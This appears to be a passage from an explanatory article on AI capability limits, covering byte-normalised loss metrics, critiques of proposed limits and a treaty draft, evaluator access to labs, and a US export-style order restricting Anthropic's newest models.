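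The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had published nothing comparable. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have prevented it from doing so, because the company was in a restricted period until 14 December after it went public.

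Most companies' figures are not comparable. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 250 larger tokens with 0.96. The first looks better, but both have a total loss of 240 and predict the file equally well. Microsoft suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which solves this problem. A shared test file would be harder to arrange, because companies could train their models on a public file, and someone they all trusted would have to keep a private one.

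The metric also misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have allowed o1 and every other reasoning model up to GPT-5.2. No model can predict text perfectly, so progress on the metric will slow near some unknown minimum. Pachocki expects even small gains near that minimum to bring large jumps in capability.

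OpenAI's proposal leaves out the details that would make a limit binding. Diario TI, citing The Next Web, reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### The case against limits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expected the leading companies to write rules that only they could afford to follow. Costly audits could have that effect. A capability limit that applied to every company could instead help those that are behind, because they would keep advancing while the leaders waited at the limit.

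MIRI's draft treaty would concentrate power more directly, since the American and Chinese governments would at first be the only members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect that control of superintelligence would then fall to between one and ten people. This reply is weaker if superintelligence would otherwise be far off, because the treaty would create its new powers immediately.

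Limits could also make AI companies harder to scrutinise. A ban on teaching or publishing some methods would apply to critics and independent researchers as well as to companies. Secrecy already hinders the outside checks that companies have promised. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluator METR did examine Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff, and published an estimate that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But its public report was redacted, so readers have to trust METR on whatever was left out.

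In June 2026 the US Commerce Department abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, presumably Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that the department cited undefined national security concerns. Taken literally, the order excluded foreign safety researchers and allied governments' testers as well as potential attackers. Outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified because they did not know what the danger was.

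Such restrictions can also weaken defence. A foreign company that wanted to use the two models to repair its software would have lost access at the same time as a foreign criminal. The criminal might switch to an open-weight model, which no government can recall. Amodei himself argues that well-built AI is likely to be one of the best defences against misused or carelessly built AI.

Scher and colleagues think defence will not be enough, because attackers may exploit new capabilities before defenders can protect every system, and some weapons may have no affordable defence. Their argument is strongest if a treaty holds back every developer, including attackers, because defenders then lose better tools but face weaker attacks. If some developers disobey the treaty, defenders fall behind them.
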